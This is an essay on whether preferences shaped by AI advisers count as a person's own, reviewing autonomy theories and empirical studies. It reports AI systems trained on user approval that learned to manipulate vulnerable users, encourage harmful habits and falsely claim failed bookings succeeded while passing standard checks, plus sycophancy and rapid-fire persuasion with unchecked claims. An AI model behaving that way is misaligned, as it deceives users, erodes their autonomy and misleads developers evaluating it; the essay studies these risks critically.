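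Authenticity may also protect patients. *The need for authenticity-based autonomy in medical ethics* argues that without it, others may restrict or override a patient's high-stakes choices simply because they disagree. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. Her doctor thinks her belief is false, but forty years of devout practice are good evidence that the refusal is her own.

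Evidence of this kind may be safer to use only to support a decision. A long record that fits the decision gives the doctor a reason to accept it, but a poor fit, as Anna's case shows, is not a reason to reject it. Anyone who uses this rule has to accept that it would also support the decisions of a person whose whole character came from indoctrination.

### What the Claude conversations can show

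A doctor can at least question Anna, whereas Sharma and colleagues had only transcripts for their study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, all from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and Claude models classified the conversations.

The researchers count a value judgement as inauthentic when it does not fit the person's own values, meaning principles that guide them across many situations, not shallow preferences. In one example, a person thinks a forest matters, but a discussion with an AI pressures them, without their noticing, to believe that economic needs should override protecting it. Anthropic's own summary of the study describes someone deciding whether to quit a job who starts to weigh title and pay above the creative fulfilment that he really values. A clinician could find both people fully capable, and the researchers would still say that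 the conversation had disempowered them.

But transcripts rarely reveal a user's deeper values, so the researchers usually could not compare those values with her judgements. Instead, they measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to a mismatch between the two. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's medicines and much of what she understands about her illness. The potential exists even if the doctor never abuses that power.

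For value judgements, the main sign is that the user lets the AI do the judging. A case is mild if someone asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to a person after three dates and gets a firm yes. A single answer can be enough for a moderate case if the AI confidently tells a user to give up art and study engineering, as her parents wish. In a severe case, the user says she trusts the AI's judgement more than her own and relies on it for decisions about her divorce, her children and her career.

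| Could lead the user to | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that are not her own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that do not fit her values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1% of those about software.

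The scale measures deference more directly than changes in values. Pushing back lowers a user's rating, so someone who argues for an hour and is gradually won over may score low. The instructions also exclude conversations in which the AI only agrees with value judgements the user has already made. Nadia would probably get a high rating, but the student would not if she said looks are what matter and the AI warmly agreed, even though the agreement might make her preference harder to question.

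To validate the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of potential and four for conditions such as emotional attachment that may make harm more likely. The model's rating matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. One level is a substantial error on a four-level scale, because it can separate mild from moderate, and many of the study's results count only cases rated moderate or worse. With only one human rater, the study could not measure how often two people would agree. A smaller model had first filtered out most conversations, and in a separate check it discarded about 12% of those that the full classification rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

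Good agreement would show that the model applies the definitions as the human rater does, but not that either can recognise a judgement that is not the user's own.

Outsiders have some access to such records. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups ran studies on samples of roughly 250,000 conversations, though none studied distorted values. The researchers write questions, Claude answers them for each conversation, and the researchers see only the categories and percentages. Anthropic acknowledges that a poorly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. One of the groups, at Stanford University, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote. This is consistent with severe cases being rare.

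### Regret and approval as evidence

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had led to actual harm. One sign that an action did not fit a user's values was regret. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then told Claude "it wasn't me" or said they should have listened to their own intuition. The researchers found evidence of such actions in 0.018% of conversations (about 270) and of users adopting false beliefs in 0.048% (about 720). They found no case of an actual inauthentic value judgement. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since few people return to the same conversation to say they were misled.

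Regret is relevant evidence because a person who says "it wasn't me" is disowning what she did, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns his craving. But many of these messages ended in rejection or a worse quarrel, and people are quick to disown a plan that has failed. If a message had won the partner back, its sender might have said it was what she meant.

The opposite error is more serious. Someone whose values really had changed would judge the change by her new values and regret nothing. We would therefore expect no regretted value judgements whether such changes were very rare or very thorough. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs, for example, went on believing them.

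Approval is even less reliable. The favourable ratings for potentially disempowering conversations came from a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Approval was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was also below average where value judgements were classified as inauthentic, but the researchers had found no confirmed example to test that classification against. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

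### Weighing mistakes against paternalism

An outsider can err by accepting a preference that is not the person's own or by rejecting one that is. When few preferences are inauthentic, even a good test can flag more authentic preferences than inauthentic ones. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 refusals of treatment are inauthentic, and that an assessor detects 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. She will flag 40 inauthentic refusals and 95 authentic ones, so about 70% of the refusals she flags will be authentic. No existing test of authenticity is known to be this accurate.

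How much these errors matter depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads Anna's doctor to check that she has understood, explain the operation in another way or ask a colleague to confirm the facts, as Ahlin suggests, the 95 lose little. If it leads to forced surgery, each of them is seriously wronged, and this will happen most often to those whose values the assessor finds strange. Critics who call demanding theories of autonomy disrespectful have this danger in mind.

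Accepting too many preferences as authentic can also do harm, because some choices, such as amputation, are permanent. If waiting is safe, it is reasonable to delay an irreversible choice, because this gives the person time to reconsider without putting someone else in charge. When another party stands to gain, the law of undue influence can also make that party explain itself. The doubt then counts against whoever did the influencing, and the person influenced keeps her right to decide.

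The table lists the evidence available for each kind of test and the mistakes an outsider is most likely to make with it.

| Test | Facts it turns on | Evidence an outsider could get | Likely to accept wrongly | Likely to reject wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order endorsement | Whether she wants the preference to move her | What she says, and whether she tries to keep the preference or get rid of it | Endorsement that an influencer produced along with the preference | Someone who grumbles about a habit she has no wish to lose |
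| Acceptance on reflection | How she would respond to the preference's history | Records, witnesses, and her reaction when she hears the history | Someone who has heard a flattering or incomplete history | Someone unsettled by a hostile account |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Whether she can recognise the relevant reasons and act on them | A capacity interview, and what she does when the facts change | A fluent person who is blind to the one reason that matters | Someone who sees the reason but gives it little weight |
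| Caring | A lasting pattern of emotions and desires | Long observation by family or carers | Fear or dependence that looks like devotion | Undemonstrative people, and cares that the observers dislike |
| Self-respect and answerability | Her attitude to herself and her openness to criticism | Conversation, and whether criticism ever changes her mind | A confident person who has absorbed a demeaning norm | Shy people, and people who think the critic has no right to ask |
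| Real power over her life | Her rights, money and freedom to leave | Documents, accounts and witnesses | Someone with formal rights that she dare not use | Someone like the monk, who chose to give up control |
| Limits on content | What the preference is for | Usually the preference itself | A respectable wish that somebody planted | An unpopular wish that she has thought through |

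## How an AI system could pass each test by shaping the person who is tested

A judge who suspects undue influence is outside the relationship she examines. People who ask an AI adviser about their lives may find it harder to get an independent check like this. If Nadia comes to want her adviser to make most of her decisions, her friends may ask whether she endorses that wish, but months of conversation with the adviser could have shaped both the wish and her answer.

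An influencer is anything that can predictably change what people want, such as a person, an institution or an AI system. When an outsider wrongly accepts a preference as authentic, the error is often accidental, as when a shallow interview misses a blind spot. An influencer can also cause such errors.

### Changing the person to fit the test

Some tests, like Frankfurt's, depend only on the state a person ends up in: what she wants, what she thinks of wanting it and how she feels about it. An influencer who can change what she wants can often change what she thinks of wanting it, because people form both attitudes partly by talking to others. So for many preferences an influencer might favour, there is a state in which she has the preference and passes the test. If the influencer can bring about that state, passing the test does not show that the preference is her own.

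A hypnotist who implants both a wish and approval of that wish shows that someone can, in principle, make a preference pass a test of endorsement by shaping the person tested. AI systems make the problem practical. If a developer keeps whichever version of a system leaves the most people endorsing their preferences, and some versions change people's standards, the developer will tend to keep those versions.

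Passing a test can still be good evidence that a preference is authentic when nobody is trying to produce a pass. The result stops being reliable once someone shapes the person so that they pass.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A system rewarded according to a signal has an incentive to influence the source of that signal. They trained a small language model, which already behaved safely in most of their scenarios, on the approval of simulated users played by other language models. Some of these users wanted support for a harmful habit, and others wanted a ticket the system couldn't book. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the harmful habits and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

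In a further experiment, only 2% of the users seeking support would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise this 2% from hints about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard checks for flattery and offensive language, so a developer could easily miss the change.

Williams and colleagues designed these users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training on approval can favour, not how many real people would give such approval. The model mostly found users whose approval was easy to get, and did not need to change what they approved of. But over a longer period, a system could do that too. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* observes that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helps create.

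### Three assistants: an invented example

Suppose three AI assistants each advise 100 people on whether to let an AI system make most of their everyday decisions. The assistants and all the figures are invented.

Informer explains what delegating involves, including what people tend to regret about it. Tempter makes people want to delegate without changing their opinion of delegating, so some of them hand over their decisions and wish they didn't want to. Converter makes people want to delegate and also changes their standards, so that they come to think a sensible person does not rely on her own judgement.

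Each user then says whether she endorses the preference she now has. Researchers also match each user with a similar person who has never used any of the assistants. They show this person how the user's preference arose and ask whether they would find a preference with that history acceptable.

| Assistant | What it changes | Users who endorse their preference | Histories that matched people accept |
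|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | What people know | 80 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Tempter | What they want | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Converter | What they want and the standards they judge it by | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

A developer who uses endorsement as the test will choose Converter. The test does expose Tempter, because Tempter leaves users' standards unchanged, and by those standards they often disapprove of the new desire. Converter changes the standards too, so its users have no basis for objecting. Informer does worse than Converter partly because honest information leaves some people conflicted, for example when they learn that delegating would suit them and dislike that about themselves.

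The matched people prefer Informer by a wide margin. Of Converter's users, 95 endorse their preferences, but the matched people accept only 20 of the histories, so at least 75 users endorse a preference whose history their matched person rejects. For Informer, the minimum is 5.

The matched people would also reject some preferences that are the users' own. They judge by the standards people had before using an assistant, so they will tend to reject any history in which someone's standards improved. Suppose one of Converter's users had always thought it shameful to accept help and was exhausting himself as a result. He now sees nothing shameful in it, and he may be right. His matched person still thinks it is shameful and rejects the history. If a friend persuaded the Deferential Wife that her own wishes matter, other deferential wives might well say that the friend had corrupted her.

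A written history also leaves out much of what convinced the person. Someone who reads that a user changed his mind after three weeks of daily conversation may see only pressure, although the user remembers good arguments. Other readers may reject any history that involves advice from an AI. These reactions could explain some of the 25 rejections of Informer's histories.

Matched people can be too lenient as well. If most people in a community already distrust their own judgement, the matched people will see nothing wrong with what Converter did. The comparison also loses part of the appeal of Christman's test, which was that the person herself decides whether to accept her history.

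### Endorsement

To pass Frankfurt's test, an AI system has to produce both a desire and a wish to be moved by it. This might be very difficult for a lifelong commitment. But people have no settled attitude to most of their desires and opinions, and they will probably stand by an opinion if they think they reached it themselves. The system may then not need to shape the higher-order attitude, as long as it avoids arousing suspicion.

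Experiments with writing assistants suggest that an AI system can shape people's opinions fairly easily. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help, and the rest saw suggestions from a language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of those who wrote with the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical model had an effect of similar size in the other direction.

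Laziness explains only part of this, since people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post also wrote more in line with the model's suggestions. Among people whose opinion the suggestions contradicted, only 30% thought the suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% thought the model had influenced their argument. Among people whose opinion the suggestions supported, only 10% noticed the imbalance.

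Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team later studied over 2,500 people, using questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased autocomplete suggestions moved almost half a point towards the model's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

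Neither experiment measured higher-order desires. Still, someone who thinks the suggestions were fair and the essay her own would presumably endorse the opinion in it, so this kind of influence seems to produce endorsement as well as the opinion. The effects were modest, and an opinion about social media is very different from a commitment that organises someone's life.

Frankfurt would say that a writer who wholeheartedly endorses her new opinion is no less self-governing than before, even though someone else helped to produce the endorsement. A friend who gets a smoker to endorse his own half-formed wish to quit also changes a higher-order attitude, and most people would say the friend has helped him govern himself. Frankfurt's test gives the same result for the friend and for Converter.

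### Acceptance on reflection

Christman's test depends on more than the person's final state, because she has to accept an adequate account of how her preference arose. An influencer might give her a false account, and she would then appear to pass without meeting Christman's condition. For her to meet it, the influencer would have to make her content with the true account. Converter might manage this, since a user who now believes that sensible people distrust their own judgement could learn exactly what Converter did and be grateful.

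Often nothing in the true account would trouble anyone. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session on a screen as they talked. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers usually come up with ideas and then put them into words. This assistant offered a suggestion whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, and people began to spend their time judging suggestions, often before they had worked out their own ideas.

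Topics that the assistant raised tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, but they had less control over which ideas came up. A person who looks back on such a session will remember accepting some suggestions and deleting others, and few people would feel alienated from that history.

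It is less clear how they would react to being told that the assistant was biased. In the experiments by Naaman's team, people remained just as open to influence when they saw a disclaimer like the ones chatbots already carry. But people can't learn how their own opinions formed from a general warning that an AI can make mistakes. A closer match to Christman's test would be to replay each writer's session, show her where the assistant had steered her, and ask whether she still held the opinion.

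Non-alienation is harder to produce than endorsement when the true history of a preference includes a lie or a threat, since most people resent learning that someone deceived them. It is not much harder to produce when the influence consisted of many small suggestions. If a person accepts an accurate account of how she formed an opinion, and judges it by standards that the influencer did not supply, there is good reason to call the opinion her own. If the influencer supplied the standards too, her acceptance adds little, and asking whether she accepts how she came by those standards raises the same problem about the standards she uses to answer.

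### Responsiveness to reasons

Someone can influence a person by controlling which reasons reach her, without affecting her ability to respond to reasons. Suppose the recruiter who wants Ruth to repair pipelines tells her only about the pay, the training and the other divers, and everything he says is true. She would still refuse the job if her partner fell ill or a better offer came along, so she passes the test. The recruiter has used her responsiveness to reasons to get the answer he wanted.

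AI systems are already very good at supplying considerations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

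After 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them, they still came out 4.1 points behind. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and as slow as a human's. This limit cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, persuasiveness depended more closely on the number of claims made than on the number of accurate claims. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to think the partner had made things up.

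These people changed their minds because someone gave them what looked like reasons, so in one sense they were responsive to reasons. But if false claims work about as well as true ones, they are responding to the reasons they hear, whether or not those reasons are real. They may still have the capacity to tell the difference. Nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and many of these people might have sorted them out well enough in an afternoon. An influencer who sets the pace of a conversation can prevent people from using a capacity they have.

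Wolf's version of the test requires the capacity to tell right from wrong, and a small experiment bears on that. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral the acts in eight scenarios were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For four scenarios, a chatbot then tried to raise ratings in the lower half of the scale and reduce those in the upper half. For the other four, a different chatbot made neutral conversation. After the attempts at persuasion, high ratings fell by about half a point and low ones rose by more than a point.

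The chatbot chose its direction from the person's rating, regardless of the merits of the case. Two people who disagreed about the manager would therefore have heard opposite arguments, and both would tend to have found them convincing. This suggests that their judgements followed the conversation more than the facts about the manager. However, the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings often drift that way when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Their comparison scenarios are a weak check for such drift, because the average rating in those scenarios was near the middle from the start.

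To give someone a real and general capacity to respond to reasons, an influencer would have to teach her to check claims, tell her the drawbacks of what the influencer wants, and let her hear from people who oppose it. This would be education, and passing the test because of it is not suspicious. She would also be better able to reject what the influencer wants. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

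Responsiveness to reasons is harder to exploit than endorsement, but an influencer could still educate someone about everything except the one reason that matters. An assistant could improve the beauty-conscious student's grasp of money, health and time and never mention that her worth does not depend on her looks. Her score on almost any general measure of responsiveness to reasons would improve, and the assistant would keep its influence over her.

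### Caring

A care has to last, so one conversation cannot create one. An influencer needs to be part of someone's life for weeks or months, and until recently few could do this with many people at once. AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, can be available to millions of people every day.

If a man looks forward to his AI companion's messages all day, worries when the service is down and would grieve if the company closed it, then he really does care about the companion. He passes this test even though the company designed the product to make him care. A girl's love for her dog is just as much her own if her parents bought the dog hoping she would love it.

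Two recent experiments concern how such attachments form. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of one language model, ranging from very cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking, so differences between the groups should reflect how the system behaved rather than the kind of person who seeks out a warm chatbot.

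*AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even when it is not* (2026) reports that people who received emotional support from an AI were more likely to prefer an AI afterwards, even if they had not chosen one at the start. In its short experiments, people stated this preference immediately after the conversation, so the researchers noted that the shift might reflect only what was freshest in people's minds. They worked with OpenAI on a further study in which people used an AI daily for a month.

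These studies bear on the caring test only indirectly. A person can want to talk to an AI again without caring about it, just as someone may go back to a convenient café without caring what becomes of it. To show that people care, researchers would have to find the worry, relief and effort that go with caring and see whether they last when the product changes or a rival appears.

Even real caring gives someone a claim to protection, not a claim to decide, so whether the attached man governs himself depends on other things, such as whether he could cut down if he saw a reason to. Letting the company rely on his claim is also uncomfortable. If he would suffer without the companion, others have a reason not to take it away suddenly. The company could give the same reason for changing nothing, and the more attached it had made him, the better that reason would sound. A neighbour who introduces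 a lonely man to a choir also gives him something to care about, but she gains nothing if he can't leave.

### Self-respect and answerability

Agreeing with someone is the simplest way to raise her opinion of herself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models of the time endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. When given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

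They also asked 800 people to recall a conflict of their own and discuss it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots. One endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial systems do, and the other did not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A developer who went by these ratings would choose the flattering version, as the developer in the invented example chooses Converter.

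People who have just been told they were right will probably feel competent to answer for themselves, as Benson requires. Flattery is less likely to produce the justified self-trust that McLeod requires. But the experiment measured confidence about a single quarrel, not a sense of one's own worth. The physician's wife could be sure she was right about an unpaid bill and still think herself unfit for company.

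The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and said less about that person's point of view. Its users may have ended up with more to say in their own defence and been less willing to hear the other side. On Westlund's view, that would make them less answerable, however confidently they explained themselves.

To satisfy these requirements properly, an influencer would have to make the person as competent as she thinks she is and get her used to real critics. This too is good influence, and people depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives reports Catriona Mackenzie's view that a person can go on regarding herself as entitled to speak for herself only if others recognise that entitlement. If Mackenzie is right, nobody acquires self-respect without outside influence, and it would be absurd to hold that influence against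 the person.

The self-worth requirement also limits what an influencer can aim for. Converter gets people to delegate by lowering their confidence in their own judgement, so its users would fail Benson's test even though nearly all of them pass Frankfurt's. To produce people who pass both tests, an influencer would have to make them like Margaret, who is confident but still defers to her husband. That is probably harder, because confident people have less reason to hand over their decisions.

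### Actual power over one's life

Oshana's requirement is the only one that an influencer cannot make someone meet by shaping their mind. The woman under the Taliban would meet it only if somebody gave her money and the right to travel, and an influencer that did so would increase her control over her life.

But an influencer can leave someone's power intact and still affect how she uses it. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Everyone was free to keep the whole pound, so the AI reduced nobody's power over the money. Few people would say that these donors had stopped governing themselves, but the same method could serve a less worthy cause while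 leaving donors' power over their money intact.

Oshana's full statement of the requirement offers a partial answer. She says that a person must have power within a framework of values or principles that they have set for themselves. If Nadia's adviser has gradually set that framework for her, she does not meet the requirement, even if she has a good salary and could easily cancel the subscription. But to find out who set the framework, her friends would need one of the other tests, and the adviser may already have shaped her to pass those.

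A person can also lose power while keeping the same rights. If Nadia lets the adviser deal with her landlord, her bank and her doctor for ten years, she keeps the legal right to take over at any moment, but she may no longer know how, and a lawyer's review of her documents would not reveal this.

### Whether the changes last

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the influence. The table gives the results of the three that measured them again later.

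| Experiment | What people rated | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100 | AI had moved it 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Teng and colleagues, towards leniency | Immorality of an act, from 1 to 9 | From 7.48 to 6.98 | 6.81 after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues, towards strictness | Immorality of an act, from 1 to 9 | From 3.19 to 4.44 | 4.67 after two weeks |
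| Rahman and colleagues | Priority of personal over social values | 0.31 to 0.43 points above the comparison group | Close to zero at the next task |

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on a series of real dilemmas and fill in a questionnaire about their values. For the middle dilemma, most of them could talk for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything, and had mentioned no values in the instructions. The rest read a fixed set of considerations written by the same models.

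After talking to a model, people gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to their obligations to others. All three models shifted people in the same direction, and people's ratings of the models did not predict how far they shifted. So even an assistant like Informer, which is meant only to inform, may affect which of a person's values seem most important while she is deciding.

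The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, when nobody had an AI to talk to. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values active during a particular judgement from a person's broader ordering of values, which usually changes slowly over years. A conversation that affects only the active values does not make someone a different person, but it can still matter a great deal if she resigns from her job during those ten minutes.

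The two-week result from Teng and colleagues is the best evidence of persistence, but it does not establish the lasting change in moral values claimed in their title. Only 47 people came back for the second session. They rated the same scenarios again, and some may have remembered the discussion or their earlier answers. A person whose values had changed would presumably judge new cases differently too, and sometimes act differently. The overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers had disappeared after two weeks.

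Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed 2,782 people and found that about one-seventh of the AI's effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later.

More lasting shifts in what people say they value seem possible. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which psychologists tried to change people's priorities, for instance by asking them to give reasons for a particular value. The effects were small to medium, and researchers could still detect them four weeks after one 30-minute exercise. But those participants knew which values they were thinking about.

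None of the experiments with AI has shown that a system can change someone's lasting values. The researchers also did not test whether a changed preference would pass any of the philosophers' tests. They did not find out whether people wanted their new opinions to guide them, and they did not follow anyone's attachments for years. Their evidence mostly concerns opinions and momentary priorities, so the argument that an influencer could produce a preference together with everything needed to pass goes further than the evidence.

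The evidence also doesn't cover long-term use. Each experiment on persuasion and writing involved a few conversations at most, and the longest study of companions or daily use ran for about a month, while many people now consult an AI every day. Small shifts might fade between conversations, as they did in Rahman and colleagues' study, or the next conversation might renew them before they fade. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to these systems.

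People whose standards had changed would have no regrets to report, so researchers would learn less from asking users than from running an experiment. They could assign people at random to different systems, or to none, and compare the groups after several years. If the groups had come to value different things, the systems would have caused the difference, even if every participant sincerely said that her values were her own.

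## Rules for the influencer's conduct

If an AI adviser has changed Nadia's standards, asking her what she thinks of the change tells us little. But the adviser's developer knows what it rewarded the system for, which versions it rejected and what the system told her. We can therefore judge the influencer's conduct as well as the resulting preference, much as courts do when they require someone to explain a suspiciously large gift from a person who trusted them.

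### Whose preferences keep the score

A developer who rewards a system only for giving people what they want may still have to judge its conduct if the system can change what they want. Carroll and colleagues show why mathematically. The standard model of this kind of training has a single reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores each step from one state of the world, s, to the next, s′, through an action, a. They replace it with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. The total score is the sum of R_θ(s, a, s′) over all the steps, so somebody has to decide which θ to use.

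In their example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Showing him conspiracy material scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his converted ones. If doing nothing scores zero and each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the first showing scores −100 and each later one scores +100. Over H steps the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), which is positive when H is at least 3, so the system does best by converting him. The other obvious ways of scoring also go wrong.

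| Preferences that do the scoring | Training it resembles | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Recommender systems that learn from clicks | The system converts Bob if it has three steps or more |
| Those she has at the end | Training on people's ratings of finished answers | The system converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| Those she had at the start | Learning someone's preferences once, then optimising for them | If Bob starts out converted, the system keeps him that way, and converts him again if he recovers |
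| Every set she could come to have, each compared with inaction | Carroll and colleagues' own proposal | In Bob's case, the system may do nothing at all |

Scoring a system by the preferences people start with can harm them, even though it looks safest because the system gains nothing by making them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that scores itself by this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he comes to hate the life. The assistant changes his preferences in the course of satisfying his old ones. Updating the system with fresh preferences may not solve the problem either, since Bob, once converted, would ask for more of the same.

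Carroll and colleagues propose allowing a system to act only if every state of mind the person could reach would rate the result at least as highly as the result of inaction. Some teaching might meet this condition, but when a person's possible selves disagree sharply, often no action does. In that case, Carroll and colleagues think the developer should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. They also point out that people who haven't solved this problem still manage to help friends whose preferences change, so a system might behave acceptably even if nobody can define the best way for it to behave.

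The paper acknowledges that its reward functions cannot directly score a change from one state of mind to another. A woman might not mind which opinion she ends up with, but mind very much if someone tricks her into it. The model therefore leaves out how the influencer changes her mind, which is what rules of conduct govern.

### Limiting how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model by adding limits on the change itself. They think AI systems inevitably influence preferences, so the task is to govern the influence. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and general values. A system should try to improve a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

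1. Inner coherence: the layers of her preferences do not conflict too much over the whole period.
2. Reflective endorsement: by the preferences she has at the end, she is not too dissatisfied with what happened.
3. Bounded influence: her preferences do not move too far, or too fast, from where some baseline would have taken them.
4. Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences do not, on average, get worse.
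5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Converter, the invented assistant that changes people's standards along with their wants, would easily meet the first two conditions. Its users' wants and standards agree, and the second condition depends on the preferences that Converter gave them. The fourth would rule out lies, but Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from it, and Converter can persuade someone that sensible people defer without stating a false fact. The fifth matters most when the system is unsure what a person wants, and Converter's users are very clear about what they want.

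Bounded influence therefore has to be the main constraint. It limits how far the average preferences that a system would produce can differ from the average under the baseline. One cap applies to the gap at each moment, and another to the sum of the gaps over time. A developer could estimate these gaps with a randomised experiment, without relying on people's approval of how they had changed.

But the condition limits how much the system influences users, regardless of how it does so. A patient manipulator could stay under both caps, while a friend who persuaded the Deferential Wife that her own wishes matter might exceed them in a month. Because the condition compares averages, a system that pushed half its users one way and half the other could also change all of them while its measured influence stayed at zero.

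Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where someone's existing path reflects discrimination or addiction, and they suggest that an AI tutor's baseline could be a human tutor. They leave open which baseline, caps and measure of distance to use, and say each choice involves value judgements. Choosing a human tutor as the baseline assumes that a human tutor's influence is acceptable.

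### Five rules and how to evade them

Rules about how to influence people would fill part of this gap. The simplest is to use only means one would disclose. Hidden sales targets violate this rule, since they work less well once people know about them. An auditor could read the system's instructions, find out what its training rewarded, and show a sample of users where it had steered them.

A company could technically comply with the rule by being willing to explain its methods but never doing so, or by explaining them in a notice that nobody reads. In the experiments with biased autocomplete, a general warning did not make people less open to influence. Converter's developer might even be proud of its methods and happy to publish them. The rule protects Nadia only if she gets an explanation she can use before the system has changed the standards by which she would judge it.

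A persuader should also give reasons that the person can contest. Westlund requires autonomous people to hold themselves answerable for their commitments, and this rule applies a similar requirement to the persuader. An auditor could run test conversations in which a user raises a good objection and then a bad one, and check whether only the good one changes the recommendation. She could also have two users with opposite opinions ask about the same case. The chatbot that argued for leniency with people who judged an act harshly, and for strictness with people who judged it mildly, would do badly on the second test.

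Giving more reasons does not always make those reasons easier to contest. The AI system that outargued champion debaters made claims faster than anyone could check them, and a company could cite every claim as evidence that it had given reasons. Auditors would therefore have to check the pace of the claims as well as their accuracy, and whether the system mentions the strongest opposing consideration.

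An auditor can more easily check whether people can leave and hear other opinions. The sisterhood that Mary Allcard joined forbade its members to consult outsiders without permission, and an auditor could look for milder versions, such as a companion whose replies turn sulky when a user mentions seeing friends. The auditor could also cancel a subscription and find out whether users can take their records elsewhere. But being able to cancel does little for Nadia if she no longer knows how to run her own affairs, so the auditor would learn more by asking a sample of users to manage without the system for a fortnight.

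The rule that the influencer must not select for a particular resulting preference is harder to enforce. The developer who chose Converter could deny breaking it by saying they only picked the assistant with the highest endorsement. In practice, that choice selected for users wanting to hand over their decisions. An auditor therefore could not rely on the developer's stated goals and would need to compare what users came to want under the released version and under the versions the developer rejected.

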